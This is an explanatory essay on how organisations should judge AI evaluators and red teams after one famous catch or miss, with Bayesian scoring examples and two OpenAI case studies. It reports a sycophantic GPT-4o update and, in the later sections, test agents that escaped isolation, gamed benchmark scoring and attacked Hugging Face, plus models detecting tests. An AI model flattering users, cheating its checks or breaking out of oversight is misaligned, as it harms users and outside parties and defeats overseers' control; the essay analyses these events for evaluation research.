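# Judging AI evaluators and red teams after one famous catch or miss

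## What AI evaluators do, and how their warnings can turn out

An AI evaluator is a person or group that tests an AI model, or the safety practices of the company behind it, and reports what it finds. Auditors are evaluators, and so are red teams, which try to make a model or system fail, as an opponent would. The most closely watched evaluators examine frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines these as general-purpose models no more than a year behind the state of the art.

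Companies use evaluators' findings to decide whether to release a model, and governments and customers use them to decide whether to believe the company. Few of these readers can repeat the tests, so they have to judge the evaluator instead, often from one memorable case, either a warning that came true or a fault the evaluator missed. What should an organisation conclude about an evaluator from one such case, and what does it tend to conclude? Nobody appears to have measured what organisations tend to conclude about AI evaluators. Most of the evidence comes from financial auditing, forecasting, weather warnings and the psychology of judgment, and using it here means assuming that people judge AI evaluators much as they judge auditors and forecasters.

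### Who does the testing

A developer's own staff have the closest view of a model. Their reports can be long, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on threat models (accounts of how a model could cause serious harm), numbered claims with the evidence for each, limitations and an overall assessment of risk. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise when they are being tested more often than the company believes. In-house testers also work under their employer's deadlines, and Brundage and colleagues warn of pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early.

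Companies pay outsiders too. Staff of the consulting firm Accenture will red-team models and test safeguards from inside Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Some red-teaming is open to almost anyone. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes an event at the DEF CON hacker convention where more than 2,000 hackers, students and researchers attacked chatbots from several developers.

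Specialist groups outside the companies, mostly non-profits, also evaluate models. METR assesses what frontier models can do and how risky they are, Apollo Research concentrates on deception by models, and SecureBio concentrates on biological risks. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues put METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo at 15 to 20, and guessed that the specialist groups and government institutes together employed only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI. The specialist groups get their money from philanthropy and from the companies they examine.

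Governments run their own institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute, with over 100 technical staff, and the smaller US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An international network of such institutes also tests models jointly, though members' roles differ considerably. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, reviewed the network's three published exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing for one exercise and translated test data, but no document shows that it ran a model. A catch credited to the network would therefore be little evidence about most of its members.

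Credit is also getting harder to assign because evaluators now work with AI tools. Park and colleagues had 71 people look for failures in a shopping chatbot, with and without help from AI agents. The average share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.0% without help to 14.2% with it. Participants often accepted the agents' verdicts and draft reports with little change. An evaluator's record with one set of tools may therefore not predict how well they will do with another.

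### How much they get to see

Brundage and colleagues sort access by how much of the system an evaluator can see. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it uses to pick the next word. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Brundage and colleagues put a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, under grey-box access, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, say that black-box access sometimes includes it. So if a report mentions only "black-box testing", readers can't tell whether anyone read the model's reasoning.

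At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had black-box access or less, and many used the same public product as everyone else. Those who saw a model before release rarely had more than a few weeks, and often had only days. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and the UK institute got less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Brundage and colleagues list problems that can waste part of that time: very low query limits, software faults that appear only after hours of testing, and model updates partway through that invalidate earlier results.

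METR, at least, has since gained deeper access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) shared their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's. The team has six members and can publish without a company veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

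But evaluators may not be free to publish the evidence they see. The top-level conclusions about risk in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) are public, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. Two weeks earlier, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), had published a much lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review but did neither.

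If a serious fault were later found in those models, it would be a mistake to count it equally against both pieces of work, because someone who reads only the company's account has little chance of finding what the company overlooked.

### What a report contains

Brundage and colleagues describe what a full audit report should contain: the scope, including anything the evaluator could not examine; how much assurance the work provides (they propose four levels); the conclusions, with any reservations; the reasoning; and recommended repairs. At the time of their survey, public reporting was much less detailed. Outside testing usually appeared only as a passage in a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's behaviour and risks, and such passages often left out the methods. Google DeepMind frequently mentioned outside testers without naming them, which prevents evaluators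 from building a public track record.

In one of the fuller reviews, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, summarised the company's case, examined the redactions and added its own assessment.

Even a full report may not contain a simple warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but also that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If something had gone wrong, METR's defenders could have quoted the second finding and its critics the first. More broadly, Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. An evaluator's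 verdict on a vague claim tends to be hard to score. To score evaluators fairly, people need to agree in advance which fault is at issue and what will count as a warning about it.

### The four results

With that agreement in place, an examination can turn out in four ways.

| | The fault exists | The fault does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| **The evaluator warns** | Catch | False alarm |
| **The evaluator reports no fault** | Miss | Correct clean result |

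An evaluator misses a fault, in this sense, only if it examined the model for that fault. A team that tested only for cyber-attack capabilities did not miss a biological hazard, though its client may think it did. Charnock and colleagues call an undetected dangerous capability a false negative and an overestimate of what the model can do a false positive. They expect deeper access and more time to reduce both errors.

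When evaluators report, nobody knows which column of the table applies. A "clean result" is a report of no fault before anyone knows whether it is right. It may stay unresolved for years, because the worst behaviour testers produce is only a lower limit on how badly the model can behave. A miss becomes visible when the fault causes trouble. Catches and false alarms are harder to see than the table suggests.

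Suppose an evaluator appears to catch a problem, warning that a new coding agent will sometimes delete customers' files. The company believes the warning, delays the release and retrains the agent, and no customer loses a file. Nobody can tell from this outcome whether the retraining prevented losses or there were none to prevent. If the company had ignored the warning and released the agent, its customers' experience would have shown whether the evaluator was right.

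Some faults avoid this problem because the evaluator can demonstrate them immediately. If a certain prompt makes the model give dangerous instructions, the developer can run the prompt and see the result. The UK and US institutes found some safety problems in pre-release tests, and Brundage and colleagues report that the developers fixed them before releasing the models. Even then, we can only guess how much harm the faults would have done. Evaluators can seldom demonstrate what a model will do later, when other people use it or when it no longer detects that it is being tested. The developer could keep testing an unrepaired copy, but this would confirm the fault only if it appeared during those tests.

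Judging evaluators by famous cases can favor those whose warnings were ignored. Events confirm a warning most dramatically when somebody ignored it, so an evaluator whom companies listen to will tend to have fewer public vindications than an equally good one whom they ignore.

False alarms are hard to see partly because few are published. Evaluators mostly work under confidential contracts, and a developer who can comment on a draft has every reason to dispute a claim that looks wrong. This improves accuracy but also keeps evaluators' mistakes out of the public record. METR is unusually open about how this process worked in its February to March exercise. Companies could withdraw without any announcement before approving the use of their non-public information, and METR sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment.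 Some of those claims may have been true, but outsiders cannot tell whether they were or how many METR held back. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill for access to its next model have a further reason to drop a doubtful warning, and Brundage and colleagues worry that the same pressure softens sound ones.

A false alarm is also hard to prove, because someone has to show that the fault does not exist, and an evaluator who warned about it can nearly always reply that it has not appeared yet.

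### Terms for keeping score

Suppose 10 of 100 models have a serious fault. The base rate, meaning the share of all examined models that have serious faults, is then 10%. Evaluator A warns about 8 of the 10 faulty models and 18 of the 90 sound ones. Its discrimination, meaning the gap between how often it warns about faulty models and how often it warns about sound ones, is 80% minus 20%, or 60 percentage points. Evaluator A is useful even though 18 of its 26 warnings are false alarms. There are so many more sound models than faulty ones that a 20% error rate on the sound ones produces more false alarms than correct warnings.

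Evaluator B is a habitual warner, meaning that it warns about most models, faulty or sound. It warns about 9 of the 10 faulty models and 81 of the 90 sound ones. Its discrimination is zero because it warns about 90% of each kind. But it has one more catch than A, so anyone who counts only catches will prefer it.

Some evaluators give probabilities rather than a yes or no, and these are commonly scored with the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the fault existed and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An evaluator who put the chance of a fault at 80% scores 0.04 if the fault was real and 0.64 if it was not. A score is hard to interpret without a comparison. Someone who examined nothing and said "10%" about each of the 100 models would score 0.09, which looks excellent but reflects only the base rate.

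The outcome effect is any change in how people rate a decision once they know its result, whether or not the change is justified. Suppose a red team with one week chose to test whether a model would help with cyber-attacks rather than biology, and the company's board thought the choice sensible. Someone then discovers a biological fault, and the board now calls the choice poor. The lower rating is an outcome effect, and some of it may be fair, because the fault could be a sign that the team chooses its targets badly.

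Outcome bias is the mistake of rating a decision by a result that the decider could not have known. If the developer introduced the fault in an update a month after the red team had finished, the board learns nothing about the team from the fault, and marking the team down for it would be outcome bias.

Hindsight bias is the belief, once a result is known, that it was more predictable than it was. It concerns the prediction more than the decision. For example, a board member might put the chance of a biological fault at one in twenty before the release, then remember, after one is found, having thought it likely. People can notice the bias only if the original estimate was written down.

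## Two warnings at OpenAI that proved right

In April 2025 some testers at OpenAI felt uneasy about an update to ChatGPT. The company released it anyway and had to withdraw it within days. In 2026 two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and a few months later models under test attacked another company. Both warnings are unusually well documented for ones given inside an AI developer, but nearly everything the public knows about them came out after the outcome, and nobody has published the full text of either.

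### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

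OpenAI gave two different explanations. In the first, it said that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback from users, and it did not mention testers. The commentary *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* dismissed this explanation as "paper thin". On 2 May OpenAI published a longer account, disclosing that some of its testers had had doubts. Without that account, outsiders would not have known that there was a warning to credit.

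Before launching the model, OpenAI scored it on fixed sets of questions in areas such as maths and coding, and ran safety tests that dealt mostly with malicious users. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI looked at their ratings and usage. The scores generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model, but some of the expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

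OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good numbers because some experienced people had a bad feeling about it. It released the update and said a week later that this had been "the wrong call".

According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. This account doesn't show that testers caught sycophancy and the company overruled them. A model can feel slightly off because it has become curt or long-winded, and neither problem would have forced OpenAI to withdraw it. Tone and flattery do overlap, so the testers may have noticed the sycophancy without identifying it as such. Outsiders can't check, because OpenAI hasn't published what the testers wrote. OpenAI later said their assessments "were hinting at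 something important", but by then it knew what the problem was.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, even though some of its researchers were studying related problems, so this wasn't a miss by the automated tests either.

OpenAI could have worked out before the launch that it had good reason to listen to the testers. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check, since users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. In the A/B test, OpenAI then judged the finished model partly by the same sort of rating. A flattering model would tend to do well on such a test, so the good result was poor evidence that the model wasn't sycophantic. The hands-on testing was the only check that relied on neither users' approval nor a fixed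 set of questions.

OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight in final decisions, add tests for sycophancy, and in some cases let volunteers try a model early. OpenAI thus credited a method of testing, and all its expert testers share that credit, including any who noticed nothing wrong.

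Whether the method deserves the credit depends on how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. The testers' unease in April was a strong reason to wait if this was the only time they had felt it, but the company could have learned very little from it if they had found all five updates slightly off. OpenAI does not say which is closer to the truth.

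People outside the company also had some claim to credit. According to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions for a while, and the update made this much worse. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, responded by saying he had already been criticising the company. A critic who had complained about the earlier versions was arguably closer to identifying the real fault than a tester who disliked the new tone.

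### Two emails and an attack

The second warning was more specific, and the damage was worse. On 29 September 2026 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the company's models "went rogue". Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries the opening of the story. The employees worried that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the workers, the company added no security protocols.

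In July, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The fullest independent account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them began to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Flaws in the benchmark had made some of their tasks impossible to complete as intended, and much of what they posted was about ways to cheat the program that scored them. On 11 July agents began an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and about 700 eventually took part. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the scoring worked, rather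 than to steal the answers.

The incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype. The prototype mainly drove the incident, and OpenAI never intended to release it, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

METR's report is the best available account of what the agents did that week, but it can't show whether the two employees were right. Its investigators, two from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and they did not look into earlier incidents during training or how the company was running its own investigation. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, add that the three could not use the unreleased model, which ran 95% of the agents, and had to leave much of the reading to Sol, one of the models under investigation.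 METR also says it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its choices in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions.

Jackson and Ford list several chances OpenAI missed in the weeks before the attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, after an automated security alert, another team found evidence of related activity. On 5 July an outage on the message board set off a formal security incident. The attack came six days later, and OpenAI took about another week to work out what was happening.

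The employees' complaint about monitoring is a fairly close match for what happened, as the company failed for weeks to grasp what its models were doing. But OpenAI did have some monitoring, since an automated alert went off and two teams saw the right kind of activity. The failure came afterwards, when nobody put the observations together and stopped the tests. "Appropriate" monitoring can reasonably include having someone act on alerts, but it is easier to read the emails that generously once you know about the attack. In the passages the Times published, the employees did not predict that agents would organise themselves by the hundred or attack an outside company.

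Even so, their warning was much better than the testers'. They named a particular problem, poor monitoring, which is a fault whether or not any model ever escapes. They put the warning in writing and sent it to people who could fix the problem. The executives could have checked it at once by asking how many test runs anyone was watching and who would respond to an alert.

The executives answered the employees and refused, though the Times wrote that they ignored them. Whether the refusal was unreasonable at the time depends on facts that are not public, such as how much monitoring was already in place and how many other people were asking for delays for other reasons. Judging the refusal by what happened in July would be outcome bias. But the executives' reported reply does little to defend them, because they cited the release schedule and did not dispute that the monitoring was poor.

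### Whose prediction came true?

The two employees have received little personal credit because the public doesn't know who they are. Well-known critics can more easily get credit. On the day the Times story appeared, the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that this was "exactly the nightmare I have been warning about" for three years. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) describes the nightmare as a greedy company making a bad choice that causes chaos, while government does nothing. Nearly any serious accident at an AI company would fit that description. The employees would have been wrong if OpenAI's monitoring had been good, so they ran a greater risk of being wrong and deserve more credit.

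Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, claimed METR's findings as a victory for a whole school of thought. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that they were "exactly what has been predicted", and on more levels than he had thought possible. One prediction he had in mind was instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same useful things, such as knowledge and new abilities. This is a more serious claim than Marcus's because it concerns how models behave and could have turned out false. The agents in METR's report had separate tasks but still pooled their efforts, and some took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

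But Mowshowitz also wrote that readers of LessWrong, a forum where people have discussed such dangers for years, would have rejected a story with the same events as too on the nose. He links to Ajeya Cotra's list of surprising findings; Cotra is one of METR's investigators. If even these people were surprised, the earlier predictions can't have been very detailed. They may still have been broadly right, which is useful, but OpenAI could not have known from them which test to stop.

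Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had made the most extreme prediction. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. A year later, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviewed the year and gave a prominent place to the escaped agents, describing how the agents pressured one another, chose leaders and made sacrifices for the group. The attack supports an early step in the book's argument, that developers can lose control of models that pursue aims nobody intended. It is much weaker evidence for the last step, that everyone would die, because companies could lose control of some models without that happening.

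At least one reader went from the first step to something near the last. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a long-time LessWrong reader recalls finding Yudkowsky's 2022 "List of Lethalities" intellectually convincing without quite believing it. Until the attack, the writer doubted, deep down, that extinction or a serious loss of control was plausible within a few years. This is only one anecdote, but it shows how a single dramatic event can make a much larger set of warnings more credible, even though most of them are about things that haven't happened.

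Many security specialists thought the attack vindicated their field. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, said the incidents so far had generally been security incidents, and that better security practices might be a more attainable place to start than alignment, the problem of making models want what people want. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* contrasts this view with that of Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

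Dinaburg has an interest too, since security companies sell the remedy he recommends. Not everyone in his industry thinks the old methods are enough. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, told Hall that when 10,000 agents work together, they will find a way in at some point.

The employees' emails fit the security specialists' view better than the other camp's, because they were about neglected monitoring and, as far as anyone has reported, contained no theory about the aims of AI models. Joshua Saxe, of the company Abundant Security, told the Times that OpenAI's security was about what you would expect from a laboratory that had grown very fast in four years and cared more about beating its rivals than about its infrastructure. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times story, includes his remark.

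Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that AI should be treated as a normal technology, tried to find a middle position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). They agree with the security specialists that OpenAI took inadequate precautions, and they think known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the attack. They don't expect those methods to remain enough without further research, because agents are becoming more capable and some of the methods that will be needed do not exist yet. They therefore join the safety community in calling for urgent work on the problem, but they would put extra money into controlling agents before trying to improve the agents' aims.

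They also believe that the attack supports their theory, particularly its claim that dangerous behaviour will become visible while it is still far from causing serious harm. Unlike Marcus, they list what they got wrong. They paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking. The second of these is what the two employees warned about. Admissions like this make it easier to judge forecasters because readers can count their misses as well as their successes.

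Several groups with conflicting views each found their own confirmed, which is a reason to doubt that the attack is a good test of any of them. Both the safety writers and the security specialists would have expected capable agents to break out of a badly guarded test eventually, so the breakout does little to help us choose between them. The details help a bit more. The missed alerts favour the security reading, but OpenAI also found evidence that its training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If so, better security would have fixed only part of the problem.

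Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and long-standing critic of its safety policies, blamed both, saying that the controls were poor and that sloppy training had made the models inclined to do such things. Anthropic has moved between the two explanations. In July it said that three break-ins by its own models during testing were more operational failures than alignment failures. Hall reports that after finding a fourth, it put more emphasis on the models' reckless reasoning. Both explanations are probably partly right, and if so, what happened in July does not prove anyone right about everything else they believe.

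### Apollo's case for evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested a model only in its final form, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. This part of the argument is convincing, since OpenAI never planned to release the prototype that ran most of the agents, and evaluators who saw only models headed for release would never have seen it. Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol might have revealed some tendency to cheat, but they would hardly have shown what hundreds of agents do together. It would be unfair to count the attack as a miss for evaluators who had tested only released models.

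Apollo also gives general reasons to look beyond the final model. A misaligned model could do serious damage while only its developer is using it, for instance by trying to corrupt its successor. Many risks also depend on company procedures that an evaluator can't discover by questioning the model, such as whether monitors cover every use of it. Finally, models can sometimes tell when someone is testing them. Apollo proposes "embedded" evaluators with access like an employee's, as METR's team at Anthropic now has.

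Embedded evaluators might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's own staff already had employee access. Two teams saw signs of what was going on, two people wrote to executives about the monitoring, and the tests continued. An outsider may find it easier to go public, but knowing about a problem does not by itself give anyone the power to stop it. The day after making its case, Apollo Research itself warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the arrangement might achieve little if evaluators' findings had little influence on a company's decisions.

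Apollo stands to gain from wider access, and it disclosed that it had been taking steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator. This interest gives little reason to doubt the claim about final-model tests, because readers can check that claim against OpenAI's technical report. It matters more for the claim that embedded evaluators would do better, which no track record yet supports.

### Whom people trusted afterwards

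The only documented change from the 2025 case is OpenAI's promise to give expert testers more weight. No public example seems to exist of the company later holding back a launch because its testers felt uneasy. The executives' reply to the two emails is not encouraging, since they again went ahead after experienced staff warned them. However, that warning was about security, while the promise was about how models behave towards users.

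In August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one source in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). This was a month before the Times revealed the emails, so it was not a response to that story. No published account mentions that OpenAI consulted the two employees, promoted them or gave their later warnings more weight, though it may have done so privately.

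The clearest gains went to outside organisations. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors. They may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements fall short of this pledge (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

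It is hard to say how much of this was due to the attack. Altman made his pledge in response to a similar one by Anthropic, and OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled its commitments under an accord with the White House. Apollo presents its pilot as a continuation of earlier joint research with OpenAI. Without the attack, OpenAI might still have let evaluators in, but later or on worse terms.

Politicians also began to listen to evaluators. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), Apollo's chief executive, Hobbhahn, describes testifying to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. Three weeks earlier, a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) had cited a new warning about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. Safety researchers, including those OpenAI had relied on to investigate the attack, said technical changes in Astra could make a similar investigation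 harder in future. The senator had a better reason to trust the investigators than a prediction that came true, because they had spent days reading the agents' written reasoning and were talking about whether they could do the same work again.

### The warnings that nobody counted

OpenAI employees gave other warnings besides the two emails. Some had been raising concerns about security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to five people cited by AsiaOne. These employees told top executives and the board that they thought the company's controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get hold of sensitive information fairly easily.

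In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, and prosecutors charged one of its engineers with planting it. Several former employees said they weren't surprised. But the complaints AsiaOne describes were mostly about who could read the company's code and research documents, which is a different problem from a hidden microphone. According to a court filing, the engineer also used an internal AI tool to look up documents about executives' travel and meetings, which is closer to what the employees had feared. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company's recent actions showed its security programme "doing its job", so both the company and its critics could take encouragement from the events.

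Reporters looked for these warnings because something had gone wrong. If the agents had stayed where they were supposed to, the Times would probably not have written about two emails asking for better monitoring, however sound they were. Lists of incidents don't solve this problem. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Such a list helps researchers study what models do, but it leaves out every warning that no incident followed.

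Suppose OpenAI's employees sent executives ten serious warnings in the first half of 2026, and five were about real faults. An executive who dismissed the two emails would have dismissed people who were right half the time. If employees had instead sent 200 warnings, and the same five were about real faults, the executives would have had a much better excuse, though they should still have checked a complaint this easy to check. The newspaper story would have been the same in both cases. OpenAI has told the Times that it has internal channels for reporting safety concerns, so it may have records showing which case is closer to the truth, but it does not appear to have published them.

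## How much one catch or one miss should change trust

A company with good records of past warnings could work out how much one correct warning should raise its trust in whoever gave it. It would use Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that gives the right size for a change of belief when new evidence arrives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets out several versions, and the handiest one here uses odds:

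new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds of 4 to 1 equal a probability of 80%. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the observation should not change anyone's mind, however dramatic it is.

Suppose a company has hired an evaluator and doesn't know how good it is. These are three possibilities, with rates chosen only for illustration:

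| Kind of evaluator | Warns about faulty models | Warns about sound models |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminating | 80% | 10% |
| Habitual warner | 90% | 70% |
| Weak | 20% | 10% |

### One catch and one miss

The company first thinks the evaluator is equally likely to be discriminating or weak, so the odds are 1 to 1. The evaluator then flags a model that turns out to be faulty. A discriminating evaluator flags 80% of faulty models and a weak one flags 20%, so the likelihood ratio is 4. The odds become 4 to 1, and the company should be 80% confident that the evaluator is discriminating.

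If the alternative is a habitual warner, the same catch has a likelihood ratio of 80/90, or about 0.89. The company's confidence should fall slightly, from 50% to 47%, because habitual warners catch more faulty models than discriminating evaluators do. Each further catch would lower it again, to 24% after ten in a row with no other evidence.

Suppose the evaluator misses the fault instead. A discriminating evaluator misses 20% of faulty models and a weak one misses 80%, so confidence that this evaluator is discriminating falls from 50% to 20%. If the alternative is a habitual warner, who misses only 10%, confidence rises from 50% to 67%, even though a miss is a failure. Someone who warns about nearly everything seldom misses a fault, so a miss suggests the evaluator isn't a habitual warner.

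A real company would have to consider all three kinds of evaluator at once. If it initially thought them equally likely, after one catch it should put the chance of a habitual warner, which warns about most models, at 47%, a discriminating evaluator at 42% and a weak one at 11%.

### The record on sound models

Suppose the evaluator who made the catch has also examined ten sound models and raised one false alarm. A discriminating evaluator correctly reports no fault in 90% of sound models and a habitual warner in 30%, so each of the nine clean results multiplies the odds that the evaluator is discriminating by 3. The false alarm divides them by 7. Together the ten results multiply the odds by about 2,800. With the catch included, the odds are about 2,500 to 1, so the company should be more than 99.9% confident that it hasn't hired a habitual warner.

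| What the company sees | Chance of "discriminating" against "weak" | Chance of "discriminating" against "habitual warner" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| One catch | 80% | 47% |
| One miss | 20% | 67% |
| One false alarm | 50% | 12.5% |
| One correct clean result | 50% | 75% |
| One catch, plus ten sound models with one false alarm | 80% | over 99.9% |

Nearly all the information about whether the evaluator is a habitual warner comes from the sound models. If it had missed the faulty model instead of catching it, the company should still be more than 99.9% confident. If serious faults are rare, most evaluators also see mostly sound models. People who review evaluators only after a disaster ignore their record on these models.

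Discriminating and weak evaluators both give warnings on 10% of sound models, so the company can tell them apart only by how they handle faulty ones. Three catches out of three would raise its confidence that the evaluator is discriminating rather than weak from 50% to 98%. If the company began by thinking all three kinds equally likely, then saw one catch and the results on the ten sound models, it would be left with a 20% chance that its evaluator is weak and almost no chance that it is a habitual warner.

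People seem to handle such evidence poorly even when given the rates. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, told 500 people how many spades and diamonds each of two decks held, showed them one card, and asked which deck it had probably come from. People reacted to very weak evidence as if it were more than twice as strong as it was, and to very strong evidence as if it were about two-thirds as strong. They went from overreacting to underreacting at about the point where a card should have moved them from 50% to 64%. They also reacted less to several cards than to a single card that was equally strong evidence.

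If people treat evaluators as they treat cards, they will give too little weight to a long run of correct clean results. The experiment may even overstate how well people weigh evidence, since nearly all the participants could tell which deck a card favoured. Someone who hears about a famous catch will probably take it as a sign of good judgment, though it is slightly stronger evidence that the evaluator warns habitually.

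### Luck among many evaluators

So far the company has picked its evaluator first and watched what happened. More often it hears of an evaluator because of the catch.

Suppose 20 evaluators know nothing, and each independently warns about a random 10% of models. If a model turns out to be faulty, the chance that any particular evaluator warned about it is only 10%, but the chance that at least one of them did is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. On average, two of them will have been right by luck, and either could give a convincing explanation of their warning afterwards.

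If one of the 20 evaluators had been discriminating, there would have been a 97% chance that at least one was right, compared with 88% if all of them were guessing. The news that "somebody saw it coming" is therefore almost no evidence that the field contains anyone good. Even if the company knows that exactly one of the 20 is discriminating and the rest are guessing, one evaluator's catch should raise its estimate that this evaluator is the discriminating one only from 5% to 30%.

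Lucky streaks quickly become less likely as they get longer. The chance that any of the 20 guessers correctly warns about two faulty models in a row is 18%, and for three in a row it is 2%. These chances are low only because the guessers seldom warn. If each warned about 70% of models at random, at least one would almost certainly catch three in a row.

### Judging the model and judging the evaluator

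The same rates can be used to judge a model or to judge the evaluator, and the two uses are easy to confuse. To decide whether a model is faulty, the company should compare how often this evaluator warns about faulty models with how often it warns about sound ones. For the discriminating evaluator, this likelihood ratio is 80/10, or 8. To decide whether the evaluator is any good once a fault is known, the company should compare how often different kinds of evaluator would have warned about a faulty model. That ratio was 4 for the discriminating evaluator against the weak one.

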